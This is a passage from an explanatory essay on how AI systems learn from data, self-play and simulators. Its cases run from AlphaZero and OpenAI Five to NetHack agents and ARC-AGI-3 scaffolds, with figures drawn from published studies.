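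This is much like the crossing points in translation, and it moved in the same way. Within months Facebook's DeiT, a similar network, got competitive results after training on only the competition's pictures. Its best version did so partly by learning to copy a convolutional network's answers, so it learned the old assumption from its training data.

Speech and text have similar exceptions. Wav2vec 2.0, which needed only ten minutes of transcribed speech, takes in the raw sound wave and learns its own filters. Meta's Byte Latent Transformer (2024) works from the bytes in which a computer stores text instead of a fixed list of tokens. At sizes up to 8 billion parameters, it performed about as well as token-based models trained with the same amount of computation. Engineers still often choose the older front ends because they save data and computation. OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper (2022)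 trained on 680,000 hours of audio and still used frequency bands. Models such as GPT-3 learn the lists of numbers that stand for tokens during the main training, although Brooks also describes these lists as the product of a separate step beforehand.

OpenAI's CLIP (2021) also removed the fixed list of answers. It trained on 400 million pictures from the web and their accompanying text. It learned to give a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers, so a user can type any set of descriptions and see which fits a picture best. Without using any of ImageNet's 1.2 million labelled training pictures, CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of a well-known 2015 network that had trained on all of them. The bought labels had shown that large networks were worth training, and the field later found a free supply in the captions people already write for one another.

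A narrower version of Brooks's argument still holds. Wav2vec 2.0 still needed digital sound, the Vision Transformer needed a grid of pixels, and the Byte Latent Transformer needed written text. People can record and replay all three formats, which matters for labels as well as inputs. A worker on Mechanical Turk could label a stranger's photograph only because it showed her roughly what the photographer had seen.

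### Robot hands since 2025

Brooks's essay pointed to a test that Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with him, had just published. It consisted of fifteen household tasks for humanoid robots, such as using a key and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand. The company Physical Intelligence attempted them three months later. Its *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports an average success rate of 52% and average task progress of 72%. For most tasks, the company collected under nine hours of new data.

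The company added those few hours to π0.6, a model that had already trained on a wide range of robot tasks. When it instead started from a standard model for images and text, the robot did not complete a single task and averaged 9% progress. Training on web data therefore helped little here without a large amount of robot data, which did not exist online. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Training General Robots for Any Task*, the company explains that it has to create this data itself, as Li did with labels.

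In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Holson says he had expected the key and peanut butter tasks to require force sensors, but the robots had none. A camera near the fingers shows how the rubber tips, the knife and the bread deform, and the model can estimate force from that. The company completed 11 of the 15 tasks by the magazine's count, and Holson has cut his estimate for useful home robots from at least 15 years to at least six.

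Physical Intelligence's method of gathering data probably explains part of this. A person operates the robot by remote control, repeating a task hundreds of times, while the system records the camera images and the robot's movements. Holson, whom Brooks quotes, criticizes this method because the operator gets little or no sense of touch. But for the same reason, the recording contains nearly everything the operator relied on. If a person can spread peanut butter through a robot's gripper by sight, sight is enough for that task with that gripper. A video of someone's bare hands leaves out the touch that guided them, so Brooks's objection applies more strongly to the plans of Figure and Tesla. Even there it may weaken, since Physical Intelligence also reported in December 2025 that its models become able to transfer skills from human video to robots as they are scaled up.

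A robot that succeeds 52% of the time is still far from being a usable worker. Holson warns that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make the robot fail, and that each step towards generality seems to need ten times as much data. Videos of successes are weaker evidence than a success rate. Newman (2026) notes in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that a viewer may be watching the one attempt in a hundred that worked.

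Robots can be much more reliable on a narrower task. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that a robot from the French company Gobano folded towels in an industrial laundry for 18 hours with a 99.5% success rate, at 68% of a human worker's pace. This is impressive, but it is weak evidence against Brooks. The machine is purpose-built, and the passage Brooks quotes from Holson had already listed towels among the things a robot can fold without touch, because an error of one to three centimetres does no harm.

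Other evidence from 2026 is mixed. GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) reports that a Chinese company's robot peeled an orange with its bare hands, a task for which Physical Intelligence's robot had needed a tool. In August, Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* (2026) described humanoids that broke sprint records but struggled to hammer nails. Harper, in *Bigger Brains Need Better Senses*, cites research in which even a signal showing only whether a robot hand was touching something could be critical when the hand's sense of its own position did not register that an object had moved.

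Brooks has held to most of his position. In a passage that the blog New Savanna (2026) reprinted in January, he remained confident, for at least the next ten years, that the companies have the wrong data and the wrong learning target, but he allowed that his case against learning itself might fail. Results so far suggest he underestimated what cameras can replace. His forecast about profitable humanoids remains open because nobody has yet shown the 52% tasks running at 99%.

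If touch turns out to be necessary, someone may be able to create the missing format for recording it. Brooks himself praises a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT that attaches a touch-sensing robot hand to a person's glove. The person moves the robot's fingers and feels some of the force on their joints, while a computer records the movements and sensor readings together.

### A recording format for office work

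Office work meets Brooks's standard much better than touch does. People write emails, reports and spreadsheets so that someone elsewhere can use them later. A program can also record the steps between those documents, either by saving what was on the screen along with every click and keystroke or, where the work goes through software commands, by logging each command and its result as text. Agents already produce these text logs whenever they run.

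A recorded click is harder to replay than a sound file, which plays the same way every time. The click does something else if a button has moved or a colleague has already approved the invoice. The recording also shows only what happened after that one click. To find out what would have followed from a different click, an agent needs a working copy of the software in the same starting state.

The recording may also omit what the worker relied on, as a video of hands omits touch. Suppose a clerk rejects an invoice because the supplier admitted on the phone that it was a duplicate. The screen log contains the rejection but not the reason, and a model trained on it might learn to reject invoices that merely look similar. One remedy, used with remote-controlled robots, is to restrict the person to the information and tools the machine will have. A contractor who worked only from the written task,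 the files and the software, and asked colleagues every question in writing, would leave a nearly complete record. But the job would be somewhat artificial, because much office work consists of finding out things that nobody has written down.

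## What simulators and self-play gave Go and chess programs

A Go program can always find out what a different move would have led to, because it can compute the next position from the rules. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero used this to produce its own training data, playing 4.9 million games against itself in about three days without any human examples. It then won 100 games to 0 against the program that had defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Comparing later programs that lacked some of Go's advantages helps show which advantages learning depended on.

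### How a program learns from playing itself

The program that beat Lee in March 2016 first trained on thousands of games by human amateurs and professionals (Google DeepMind, 2017). *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which starts from random moves. It has a single network with parameters θ. For any position, the network outputs a probability p for each possible move and a value v, which forecasts the result on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win).

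The program plays both sides. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations, each following a line of play from the current position. The search favours moves that have a high probability under the network, have led to good positions so far and have been tried few times. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search updates the average evaluation of each move that led there. The shares of simulations that went to each possible next move form a second set of probabilities, π, and the program draws its next move from π.

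When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. The program then labels every position in the game with the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Some labels are misleading, since a player can make an excellent move and still lose, but over millions of games such accidents mostly average out. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

l = (z − v)² − Σ_a π_a log p_a + c‖θ‖².

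The first term is large when the network predicted the wrong winner. The second term, a sum over all moves a, is small when the network gave high probability to the moves the search preferred. The last term penalises large parameters, which discourages memorising.

The improved network guides the search in the next round of games. Search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so training on those moves keeps improving the network, and each improvement also strengthens the search.

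Two months later, DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. The figures for AlphaZero come from Silver, Hubert and colleagues' *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) and its journal version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018).

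| Program | Games against itself | Training time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 4.9 million | about 3 days | 100–0 against the program that beat Lee |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 29 million | about 40 days | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 155 wins and 6 losses in 1,000 games against Stockfish |
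| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | won 91% of games against Elmo |
| AlphaZero, Go, 2017 version | 21 million | 34 hours | 60–40 against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |
| AlphaZero, Go, 2018 version | 140 million | 13 days | won 61% of games against AlphaGo Zero |

In *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, a message to a mailing list for Go programmers, Yamashita (2019) pointed out the gap between the two Go rows and asked whether it was a typing error. The rows probably describe two different runs, since the learning curves also differ. In the first version of the paper, AlphaZero took 8 hours to overtake the program that beat Lee, compared with 30 hours in the second.

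Learning from human games helped a Go network early on but left it weaker in the end than learning from self-play. Silver and colleagues trained a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict expert moves. It played better than AlphaGo Zero at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training.

Even these programs are not strictly end-to-end, because people wrote the search. Without search, the larger AlphaGo Zero network had a rating of 3,055, below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015. With search, it reached 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. When the chess program Stockfish lost to AlphaZero, it evaluated positions using features that people had designed. In 2020 its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions,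 but they kept the search they had written.

### Why one result per game was enough

A game of Go lasts about 150 moves and produces one result, which makes the reward exact but sparse. How much a program can learn from such a result depends on how predictable it was. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, then finding out whether it succeeded gives, on average,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

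bits of information. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

| Chance of success | Information per attempt | Attempts needed for one bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 bit | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 bits | 2 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.081 bits | 12 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 bits | 88 |

In the last row, a success would give the agent about 10 bits of information, but 999 in 1,000 attempts fail, and each failure gives it almost none. The formula is symmetric, so an agent that succeeds 999 times in 1,000 learns just as little from its results.

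Self-play keeps p, the chance of winning, close to one half because both sides use the same network. A beginner who played only Lee Sedol would lose every game, and the results would carry no information. Games between equals provide about one bit each, even after both players have become masters. Self-play therefore provides an automatic curriculum, a series of tasks that gets harder as the learner improves, and nobody has to write the tasks or judge their difficulty. Even odds also suit methods that compare episodes within a group, because more than 99% of groups of eight then contain both a success and a failure. At one success in a thousand, hardly any do.

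One bit per game is still very little. The results of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games would fit into about 600 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photo. Toby Ord estimates in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* that a language model in pretraining gains at most 16 bits from each token early on and about 3 by the end. At that lower rate, a page of text provides more information than the results of a thousand games of Go.

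Search was, in effect, a substitute for the dense metric that Go lacks. It gave the network a target for every move, spread over all 362 options (361 points and a pass), as well as the label at the end of the game. At 150 moves per game and 1,600 simulations per move, AlphaGo Zero ran over a trillion simulations in those three days. The simulations added no information from outside the game, because the program was working out consequences of the rules. Search was possible only because trying a move in the simulator and undoing it took almost no computation.

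The rules of Go and chess take hardly any computing power to simulate, and every game starts from the same position. AlphaZero played about 1,360 games of chess per second. Running the network took a lot of computing power, and DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. People and slow software can't practise on this scale. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) calculate in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* that a professional playing five games a day would need 11,500 years to play 21 million games.

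Language-model agents also learn from a sparse outcome reward, but they can do so with far fewer attempts. The speculative essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) suggests this is because most of the information in pretraining is about the next word and has little to do with completing a task, whereas a reward is only about completing the task. A few bits of reward can therefore change a model's behaviour a great deal, sometimes within ten training steps. This works only if the pretrained model already succeeds sometimes. AlphaZero had no pretraining and had to learn everything from its games.

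### Searching without the rules

AlphaZero's search used the exact rules to work out where each imagined move would lead. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the rules inside the search with a learned model. In their program, MuZero, one part of the network turns the current position into a list of numbers. A second part takes this list and an imagined move, and outputs a new list and a predicted reward. A third predicts good moves and the likely result from each list. The numbers do not have to describe a board, as long as the predictions match the moves the search selected and the game's outcome. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go.

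MuZero played all its training games in the real environment, which supplied the legal moves at each turn and the winner at the end, so it did not learn without a simulator, as is sometimes thought. It only did without the ability to try a move in the middle of a game and take it back. This is still useful for agents, since most software will not let them try ten different clicks from exactly the same state.

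MuZero also needed plenty of practice, using 20 billion frames for each Atari game. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) equates 200 million frames with 38.5 days of play, so 20 billion frames is over ten years of continuous play. MuZero's learned model was also less useful in Atari than in Go. Longer searches kept improving its Go, but in Atari the benefit levelled off at about 100 simulations per move, perhaps because the model's predictions were less accurate.

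### Learning from two hours of play

Ye and colleagues then modified MuZero to learn from about two hours of play per game. Their program, EfficientZero, reached a median of 109% of the human score across 26 Atari games and beat the human score in 14 of them. An earlier program, DQN, had needed 500 times as much play for a similar result.

EfficientZero's main change was a denser learning signal. MuZero trained its model of the game only on rewards, results and the move probabilities from its search. EfficientZero also predicts a compressed version of the next screen and compares it with the real one, which gives it hundreds of numbers to learn from at every step, even when no points are scored. Another change was to predict the total points over the next few steps instead of the exact moment of each point. In the tennis-like game Pong, it is easy to predict that a player who stands still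 will miss the ball, but hard to predict in which frame.

So the amount of practice needed, like the amount of paired data needed in translation, depends heavily on the method. If an agent could learn an office task from two hours of attempts, slow software would hardly matter. But many Atari games award points every few seconds, which helps EfficientZero learn, and a task that gives no reward until the end would not provide that help. Researchers had also picked these 26 games partly because existing methods could already learn them.

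### Hidden information and long games

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight over a map and see only the areas near their own units. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a game lasts about 20,000 steps, with 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions at a typical step. In April 2019 the program beat the world champions 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, although opponents abandoned many of these before the end.

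OpenAI (2019) reported that the training used about 45,000 years of simulated play over ten months, and acknowledged that so much experience can be impractical to gather outside a game or simulation. The program played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. Playing older versions helps it stay able to beat strategies it has stopped using.

The team also made the reward denser by giving the program points for collecting gold, damaging towers and staying alive, and used its knowledge of the game to choose the weights. In a smaller experiment, Berner and colleagues rewarded only winning. The program learned much more slowly but still reached a skill rating of 155, compared with about 105 for a hand-written program and 254 for the version that beat the champions. So a sparse reward worked even over 20,000 steps, at least up to a moderate level of play.

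The interface was less settled than in a board game. Dota's publisher kept changing the rules, and OpenAI kept adding to what the program could see and do. Restarting each time would have been too expensive, so the team transferred the trained network into a modified one more than twenty times. This worked, but a second network, trained from scratch for two months on the final version of the game, won over 98% of its games against the first.

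OpenAI Five was not fully end-to-end either. Hand-written rules determined which items to buy, and instead of the picture on the screen, the program received about 16,000 numbers describing the game. It also played with only 17 of the game's 117 characters.

### What agent tasks lack

Programs learned these games without human examples, without the rules built into their search, without a full view of the game, and in Atari without vast amounts of practice, though no single program did without all four. Every program could restart without penalty after a loss and received its score from the game itself rather than from a judge. The programs for two-sided games also had an opponent at their own level. Atari has no such opponent, but in many of its games even a clumsy player scores some points, so learning can begin. A simulator that takes little compute to run is not enough on its own, as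 the game NetHack shows.

Restarts are the easiest of these to reproduce for agents, because developers can copy a website or an office program and reset the copy. Exact scoring is harder to reproduce. Software tests come close, but code can pass its tests and still be wrong, and a program can't score a research report the way it can score a finished game.

Almost no agent tasks have an opponent. Negotiation and computer security do, but processing invoices does not get harder as the agent gets better at it. The agent fails every time on invoices that are too difficult and soon stops learning from ones that are too easy, so somebody has to keep finding tasks in between. Berner and colleagues expect their method to extend to zero-sum contests between two sides, provided that a computer can run hundreds of thousands of them in parallel, but most paid work does not fit that description.

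Self-play gives a program an equal opponent, but it tests the program only in situations that its own play leads to. In 2022 researchers trained an adversary to exploit KataGo, a Go program that had learned by self-play and was stronger than any human. The adversary won over 97% of its games against KataGo, although amateurs could easily beat the adversary. Real users will also put an agent in situations that it would not have invented.

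### Language models that set their own tasks

The usual substitute for an opponent is a second model, or a second copy of the same model, that writes the practice tasks. A 2017 method called asymmetric self-play did this in simple environments. One copy of the agent changed something in the environment, and the other had to undo the change or repeat it. The first copy's actions showed that the task was possible.

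R-Zero (2025) applies the idea to reasoning. One language model writes questions and another answers each of them several times. The first model's reward is largest when the second gets half of its answers right, which is also where H(p) peaks. A 4-billion-parameter model gained about 6.5 points on mathematics tests this way. Go's rules determine the winner exactly, however strong the players become, but R-Zero has no exact way to check answers, so it treats the second model's most common answer as correct. As the questions got harder over three rounds, the share of these answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63%.

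*Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) points out that most self-play with language models has stayed with mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers. The paper tries to move beyond these fields by generating answers, some of them unfaithful to their source, and using them to train a detector of such errors. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik and Dolev, 2026) extends self-play to pretraining. Its generator is rewarded for producing sequences at the edge of what a second model can predict, and it can draw on any pattern a computer program could produce. Neither model trains on human text.

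*Tool-R0* (2026) is closer to agent work. It trains a model to call software tools, using tasks that the model generates to target its own current weaknesses. The model's average accuracy on five benchmarks was 47.84%, higher than that of models trained on between 4,000 and 210,000 human-annotated examples. This is good evidence that a generated curriculum can replace human-annotated examples for this skill. But the benchmarks mostly test whether a model chooses the right function and fills in its inputs correctly, which takes far fewer steps than a typical office task, and the model still failed more than half the time on average.

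Self-play SWE-RL, which researchers at Meta and several universities published in December 2025, comes nearer to a full agent task. The model plays two roles. In one, it plants a bug in a real codebase and specifies it with tests, and in the other, it tries to repair the bug. The planted bugs become harder as the repairs improve. The model therefore has an opponent, a program can determine the winner, and the codebase can be restored after each attempt. The model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and did better than the same model trained on human-written issues and tests. Later projects also use adaptive self-play, including *SPADE* (2026) in executable synthetic environments and *SWE-growth* (2026) for software engineering with guidance from a teacher.

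## Why hand-written programs beat learned ones at NetHack

In 2021, hand-written programs beat learned ones at the dungeon game NetHack. The learned programs began with no knowledge of the game, and trial and error rarely produces the behaviour that matters most. Language models have been trained on text about NetHack and now get much deeper into the dungeon, but no published result shows one matching the 2021 winner's score.

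### The game

The player guides one character down through about 50 levels of a dungeon, finds an amulet and carries it back out, which players call ascending. Death is permanent, and each new game has different levels, monsters and treasure, so memorising a map doesn't help. A winning game takes hundreds of thousands of steps, and even good players often rely on other players' guides.

Every action in NetHack is a keystroke. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) counts 113 of them, while other studies count 121 or more than 200. Many moves take several keystrokes. To throw a dagger, the player presses "t", then the dagger's letter, then a direction. A program that pressed keys at random would produce a particular three-key sequence about once in 1.4 million tries (113³), and the throw would help only if a monster stood in the dagger's path.

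NetHack is a good training environment in other respects. The company Kakao Brain ran it at 100,000 frames per second and trained each of its networks for 10 billion steps, which take about 28 hours at that speed. A smaller team ran 480 games in parallel and trained a usable network in under a day on one consumer graphics card. The score rises during play as the character kills monsters, collects gold and goes deeper, so a learner gets more frequent feedback than in Go, where the only result comes at the end of the game. After a fatal mistake, the learner loses only the current game.

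### The 2021 challenge

Researchers at Facebook and the competition platform AIcrowd ran the NetHack Challenge for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Over 144 days, 483 entrants registered and sent in 631 submissions. Separate prizes went to the best agent that made substantial use of a neural network and the best that used none. In the final test, each submission played 4,096 games, with starting roles as different as Samurai and Tourist. The organisers ranked agents by games won and then by median score, which decided the ranking because no agent won a game.

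Hand-written programs took the top three places. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300, nearly three times that of the best entry in the neural track. Even that entry used hand-written rules to choose between skills such as eating and exploring, and a trained network only for fighting. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) puts the gap at more than four times, probably because it compares AutoAscend with networks that learned everything from play. The best of those networks came third in the neural track.

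AutoAscend keeps a record of the levels it has visited, the monsters nearby and the items it carries. It then picks among strategies that can interrupt one another. It stops exploring to fight when a monster appears, and stops fighting when it needs emergency healing. During a fight, it scores 34 possible actions with a hand-written formula and takes the one with the highest score.

AutoAscend was still not a good player. Its median score was just above what the NetHack community considers a beginner's score, while the average winning human game scores almost 7 million. The learned entries had meanwhile improved to nearly five times the median score of the 2020 baseline.

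### What the networks failed to discover

Hambro and colleagues blame three difficulties for the learned programs' weaker results. Programmers could code long-range strategies directly, such as finding a particular town, while a network choosing one keystroke at a time had to discover them. Programmers could also copy facts from the NetHack wiki, such as how well each kind of armour protects, but nobody had a clear way to give that knowledge to a network learning by trial and error. The third difficulty was credit assignment, which means working out which earlier actions led to a later reward or failure.

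A starving character in NetHack can pray for help, but praying again too soon is dangerous. AutoAscend, a hand-written program, prays when its character is fainting from hunger and has no food, and never within 500 turns of its last prayer. A programmer only needs to know this rule to write it down. To learn it, a network would have to pray at the right moment by chance, and later connect a failed prayer with one it made hundreds of turns earlier. Exploration can also fail in simpler ways. The network trained on one graphics card often spent its time opening menus instead of playing.

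The usual mathematics of reinforcement learning makes distant consequences hard to learn. Many methods train an agent to increase a discounted sum of future rewards,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r_k is the reward k steps from now and γ is slightly less than 1. With γ = 0.999, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for 37% of an immediate one, and a reward 10,000 steps away for about 0.005%. Moving γ closer to 1 gives distant rewards more weight, but the sum then also includes thousands of events that the action had nothing to do with.

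But the length of the game alone does not explain why the networks failed. AutoAscend's median game takes about 28,000 steps, not much more than the 20,000 of a Dota 2 game, which OpenAI Five learned to play. Because OpenAI Five trained against itself, even its early versions won often, whereas a weak NetHack player dies near the surface and never sees the situations it would need to practise. OpenAI Five also played for 45,000 years, or roughly ten trillion steps, about a thousand times as many as Kakao Brain gave each network. The 2021 result shows that a simulator, a score and restarts were not enough at Kakao Brain's scale, but it doesn't rule out success with more practice.

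### Copying the winner

Imitation should avoid the exploration problem, because the learner is shown good moves and doesn't have to find them. Piterbarg and colleagues altered AutoAscend to record which strategy produced each keystroke. They ran it for about 110,000 games, or over 3 billion steps, and trained networks to predict its keystrokes. Some networks also had to predict the current strategy, and some trained further with reinforcement learning in the game while still imitating AutoAscend. Each network trained for 48 hours on one graphics processor.

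| Network | Median score, imitation only | Median score, imitation and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, with a running memory of the game | 403 | 779 |
| The same, also predicting the strategy | 614 | 972 |
| Older design plus a transformer, the design behind language models | 914 | 887 |
| The same, also predicting the strategy | 731 | 894 |

AutoAscend's median score in the same study was 4,918. The best network that learned from recordings alone had a median of 914, up 127% from the older design's 403. The best network that also practised in the game had a median of 972, up 25% from the older design's 779. That was the highest median of any network in the table, and about a fifth of AutoAscend's.

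Piterbarg and colleagues then tested whether larger networks and more recorded games would close the gap. Increasing the network from 51 million to 99 million parameters made it play worse. As they increased the number of recorded games from 10 to 100,000, the gains shrank and the mean score levelled off at about 1,000, compared with 8,500 for AutoAscend. They conclude that more demonstrations alone won't be enough. The evidence supports this for the range they tested, but the networks were tiny by current standards and were trained for only two days on one processor.

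These recordings gave NetHack abundant paired data, and its keyboard and text screen had always been a fairly fixed interface. The game therefore met all five conditions on the critics' list, but learned programs still fell far short of hand-written ones. One likely reason is that the paired data was incomplete, as a screen log of office work can be. The recordings contain the screen, the keystroke and the name of the strategy, but not AutoAscend's notes on earlier levels and its belongings, which also determined its moves. Another is that an imitator makes mistakes its teacher never made, and the recordings contain few examples of how to recover from them. Practice in the game helped the older networks considerably, which fits this explanation.

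### Score and progress

Language models have knowledge of NetHack that the 2021 networks lacked, because their pretraining includes text about the game. Researchers mostly judge their play by progression, a measure from the benchmark *BALROG* (2024), which tests language models on several games. Progression is the percentage of human games that ended in a win after getting as far as the model's character did, judged by the deepest dungeon level and highest experience level reached.

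Progression and score can rank the same agents differently. An agent can raise its score by killing weak monsters near the surface, and several 2021 entrants deliberately kept fragile characters there. The characters were safer, but food was short and many starved. A player can win with as little as 12,200 points, yet one in 20 of AutoAscend's Valkyries, a strong type of character, scored over 30,000 without coming close to winning. Progression rewards depth, which can make a reckless agent look good. A character that rushes down to level 6 is probably weaker than a typical human player's character there, so its progression percentage is not the agent's own chance of winning.

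### Skills, memory and practice

Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026), in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, tested whether language models know what to do but struggle to do it one keystroke at a time. They coded 78 skills, such as exploring a level, fighting at close range and picking up armour. The model picks a skill, and the code sends the keystrokes. Across 14 models, average progression rose from 0.69% with single keystrokes to 1.98% with skills, and the cost per game fell by 86% because the models made far fewer decisions. GPT-5 reached dungeon level 4 in 3% of games with keystrokes and 84% with skills.

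The skills also made practice more productive. Cupiał and colleagues trained two small models by reinforcement learning, using the change in game score as the reward. For the same number of training updates, the average gain in dungeon depth was 7.2 times as large with skills as with keystrokes. This fits the idea that exploration is the obstacle, because a random choice among sensible skills leads somewhere new more often than a random keystroke does. However, the updates with skills also covered more of the game, because one skill can take many steps. The best model, with 4 billion parameters, first imitated a larger model and then practised, reaching a progression of 5.25%.

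A fixed library of skills can't cover every situation. In one game, a guard caught GPT-5 in a vault and wanted it to drop its gold, but no skill did that. GPT-5 could also send single keystrokes, so it used them to drop the gold and leave, then went back to the exploration skill.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues' *AUTOMEM* (2026) tries to improve an agent's memory. A 32-billion-parameter model plays the game and keeps notes in files. A stronger model reads the full record of its games, finds where the notes failed and rewrites the scaffold. For example, when a map file had thousands of duplicate entries, the stronger model changed the format to keep one entry per location. Rewriting the scaffold raised progression from 0.42% to 1.57%. Training a copy of the game-playing model on its own good memory decisions raised it to 1.85%, but with only five games per version, the second gain could easily be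 chance.

The scaffold in *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) writes every observation, action and result to one log instead of using the note-taking scheme, and the model searches the log with ordinary programming tools. Each agent played five games in a row and kept its log throughout. The log made little difference in the first game but more in later ones, when the agent could look up how it had died before.

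| Agent | Progression without the aid | Progression with it | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 models, hand-written skills | 0.69% | 1.98% | average game |
| 32-billion-parameter model, improved memory | 0.42% | 1.85% | average game |
| Kimi K3, searchable log | 5.1% | 11.3% | best of five games, averaged over runs |
| GPT-5.6, searchable log | 13.5% | 24.5% | best of five games, averaged over runs |

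The last two rows look better partly because they count only the best game in each run. The five games also shared a random seed, so an agent may have seen parts of the same dungeon more than once. Still, GPT-5.6 reached 25.7% in the first game of one run, when it had no earlier games to look up, and 40.8% in its best later game. The previous single-game record was 20.6%, by GPT-6 Astra.

### Has a learned agent passed AutoAscend?

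Among published results, Claude Opus 5.5 seems to come closest to the scores of the hand-written programs (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026, *Agent Plasticity*). The model's parameters stayed fixed, but after every ten games it reviewed the games and revised a collection of its own programs, instructions and notes for use in the next ten. Over 40 rounds of revision, its mean score rose from about 2,000 to about 6,000.

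AutoAscend's mean score was 8,556 in Piterbarg and colleagues' test, which covered every type of character. Opus 5.5 had an easier task because it played only Valkyries and had an expert guide to the game. One of its games reached 25,822 points, but one in 20 of AutoAscend's Valkyries scored higher. Opus 5.5 was limited to two hours per game, which may have held back a slow language model. Even allowing for this, AutoAscend appears to be ahead on score.

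The small model that Cupiał and colleagues trained got deeper into the dungeon than AutoAscend, reaching level 5.9 on average against 3.1, but its score was only about 1,000 and it relied on hand-written skills. GPT-5.6 may well have passed AutoAscend on progression, but Fox and colleagues compared it only with other language-model agents.

Opus 5.5 improved partly by writing code to play the game, as AutoAscend's developers had. In an early game it died while praying through raw keystrokes. It then added a rule to pray only through a control program it had written, and in the 25,822-point game the prayer healed it. The logic around the model, which *Beyond Pipelines* calls f, remains, but the model wrote much of it. *EdgeBench* (2026) includes a task in which agents write a program that plays NetHack.

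Few models can do this yet. Over the same rounds, Claude Opus 5 rose from about 1,500 to 1,900, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from about 570 to 420, even though it had improved the most per dollar in the study's board games. In chess, an expert program graded every move for the agents to review afterwards. NetHack had no such grader, so the agents had to work out which of thousands of actions were mistakes.

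### How much game-specific code strong models still need

The clearest test of this is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which the player is not given the rules. The score compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number a person needs. If a person solves a level in 20 actions and the agent takes 40, the agent scores (20/40)², or 25%.

*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) compares a general agent, whose code and prompts stay the same in every environment, with one built for ARC-AGI-3. The specialised agent sorts observations by level and attempt, requires the model to keep a written account of how the game works, and restarts failed attempts automatically, but it contains no extra rules or solutions. A third version adds only the automatic restarts to the general agent.

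| Model and reasoning effort | General agent | With automatic restarts | Specialised scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 34.9% | 45.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 52.4% | 61.4% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 77.3% | 84.6% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 91.0% | 93.3% | 97.9% |

The specialised scaffold's lead shrinks from 18 points in the top row to 7 in the bottom row, which has the stronger model. This may not mean that stronger models need less help, because scores near 100% leave little room for a lead. The scaffold removed 28% of the gap between the agent's score and 100% in the top row, and about three-quarters of it in the bottom row.

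The general agent already had instructions on when to restart, yet it did better when a script controlled the restarts. Knowing a rule and applying it every time are evidently different abilities, as Opus 5.5's prayers also suggest. The specialised agent also used more computation, over four times as much in the top row, so Rodionov's experiments can't separate the benefit of better procedures from that of more thinking.

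Specialised tools can also make a model perform worse. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, reports that hand-crafted tools hurt a 27-billion-parameter model in a prize-winning entry from Tufa Labs, and that letting the model improvise worked better. GPT-5.5 with Fox and colleagues' plain log scored 41.2% on the benchmark, close to the 45.1% of a much more elaborate scaffold, at less than a fifth of the token cost.

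NetHack agents probably need reliable code even more than these results suggest. An ARC-AGI-3 agent that forgets a rule wastes some actions and can retry the level, but a NetHack character that prays at the wrong time may die and lose thousands of steps of progress.

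## How agents that operate computers are trained in simulated workplaces

In December 2016, OpenAI released Universe, a reinforcement learning platform with more than 1,000 environments, mostly games but also small browser tasks. The agent worked through a remote desktop, where it received the screen's pixels and a reward, and acted with a virtual mouse and keyboard. A companion project, *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017), supplied the browser tasks, such as clicking a named button, picking a date or forwarding an email. Shi and colleagues also saved the web traffic of real sites so that agents could practise on copies that never changed.

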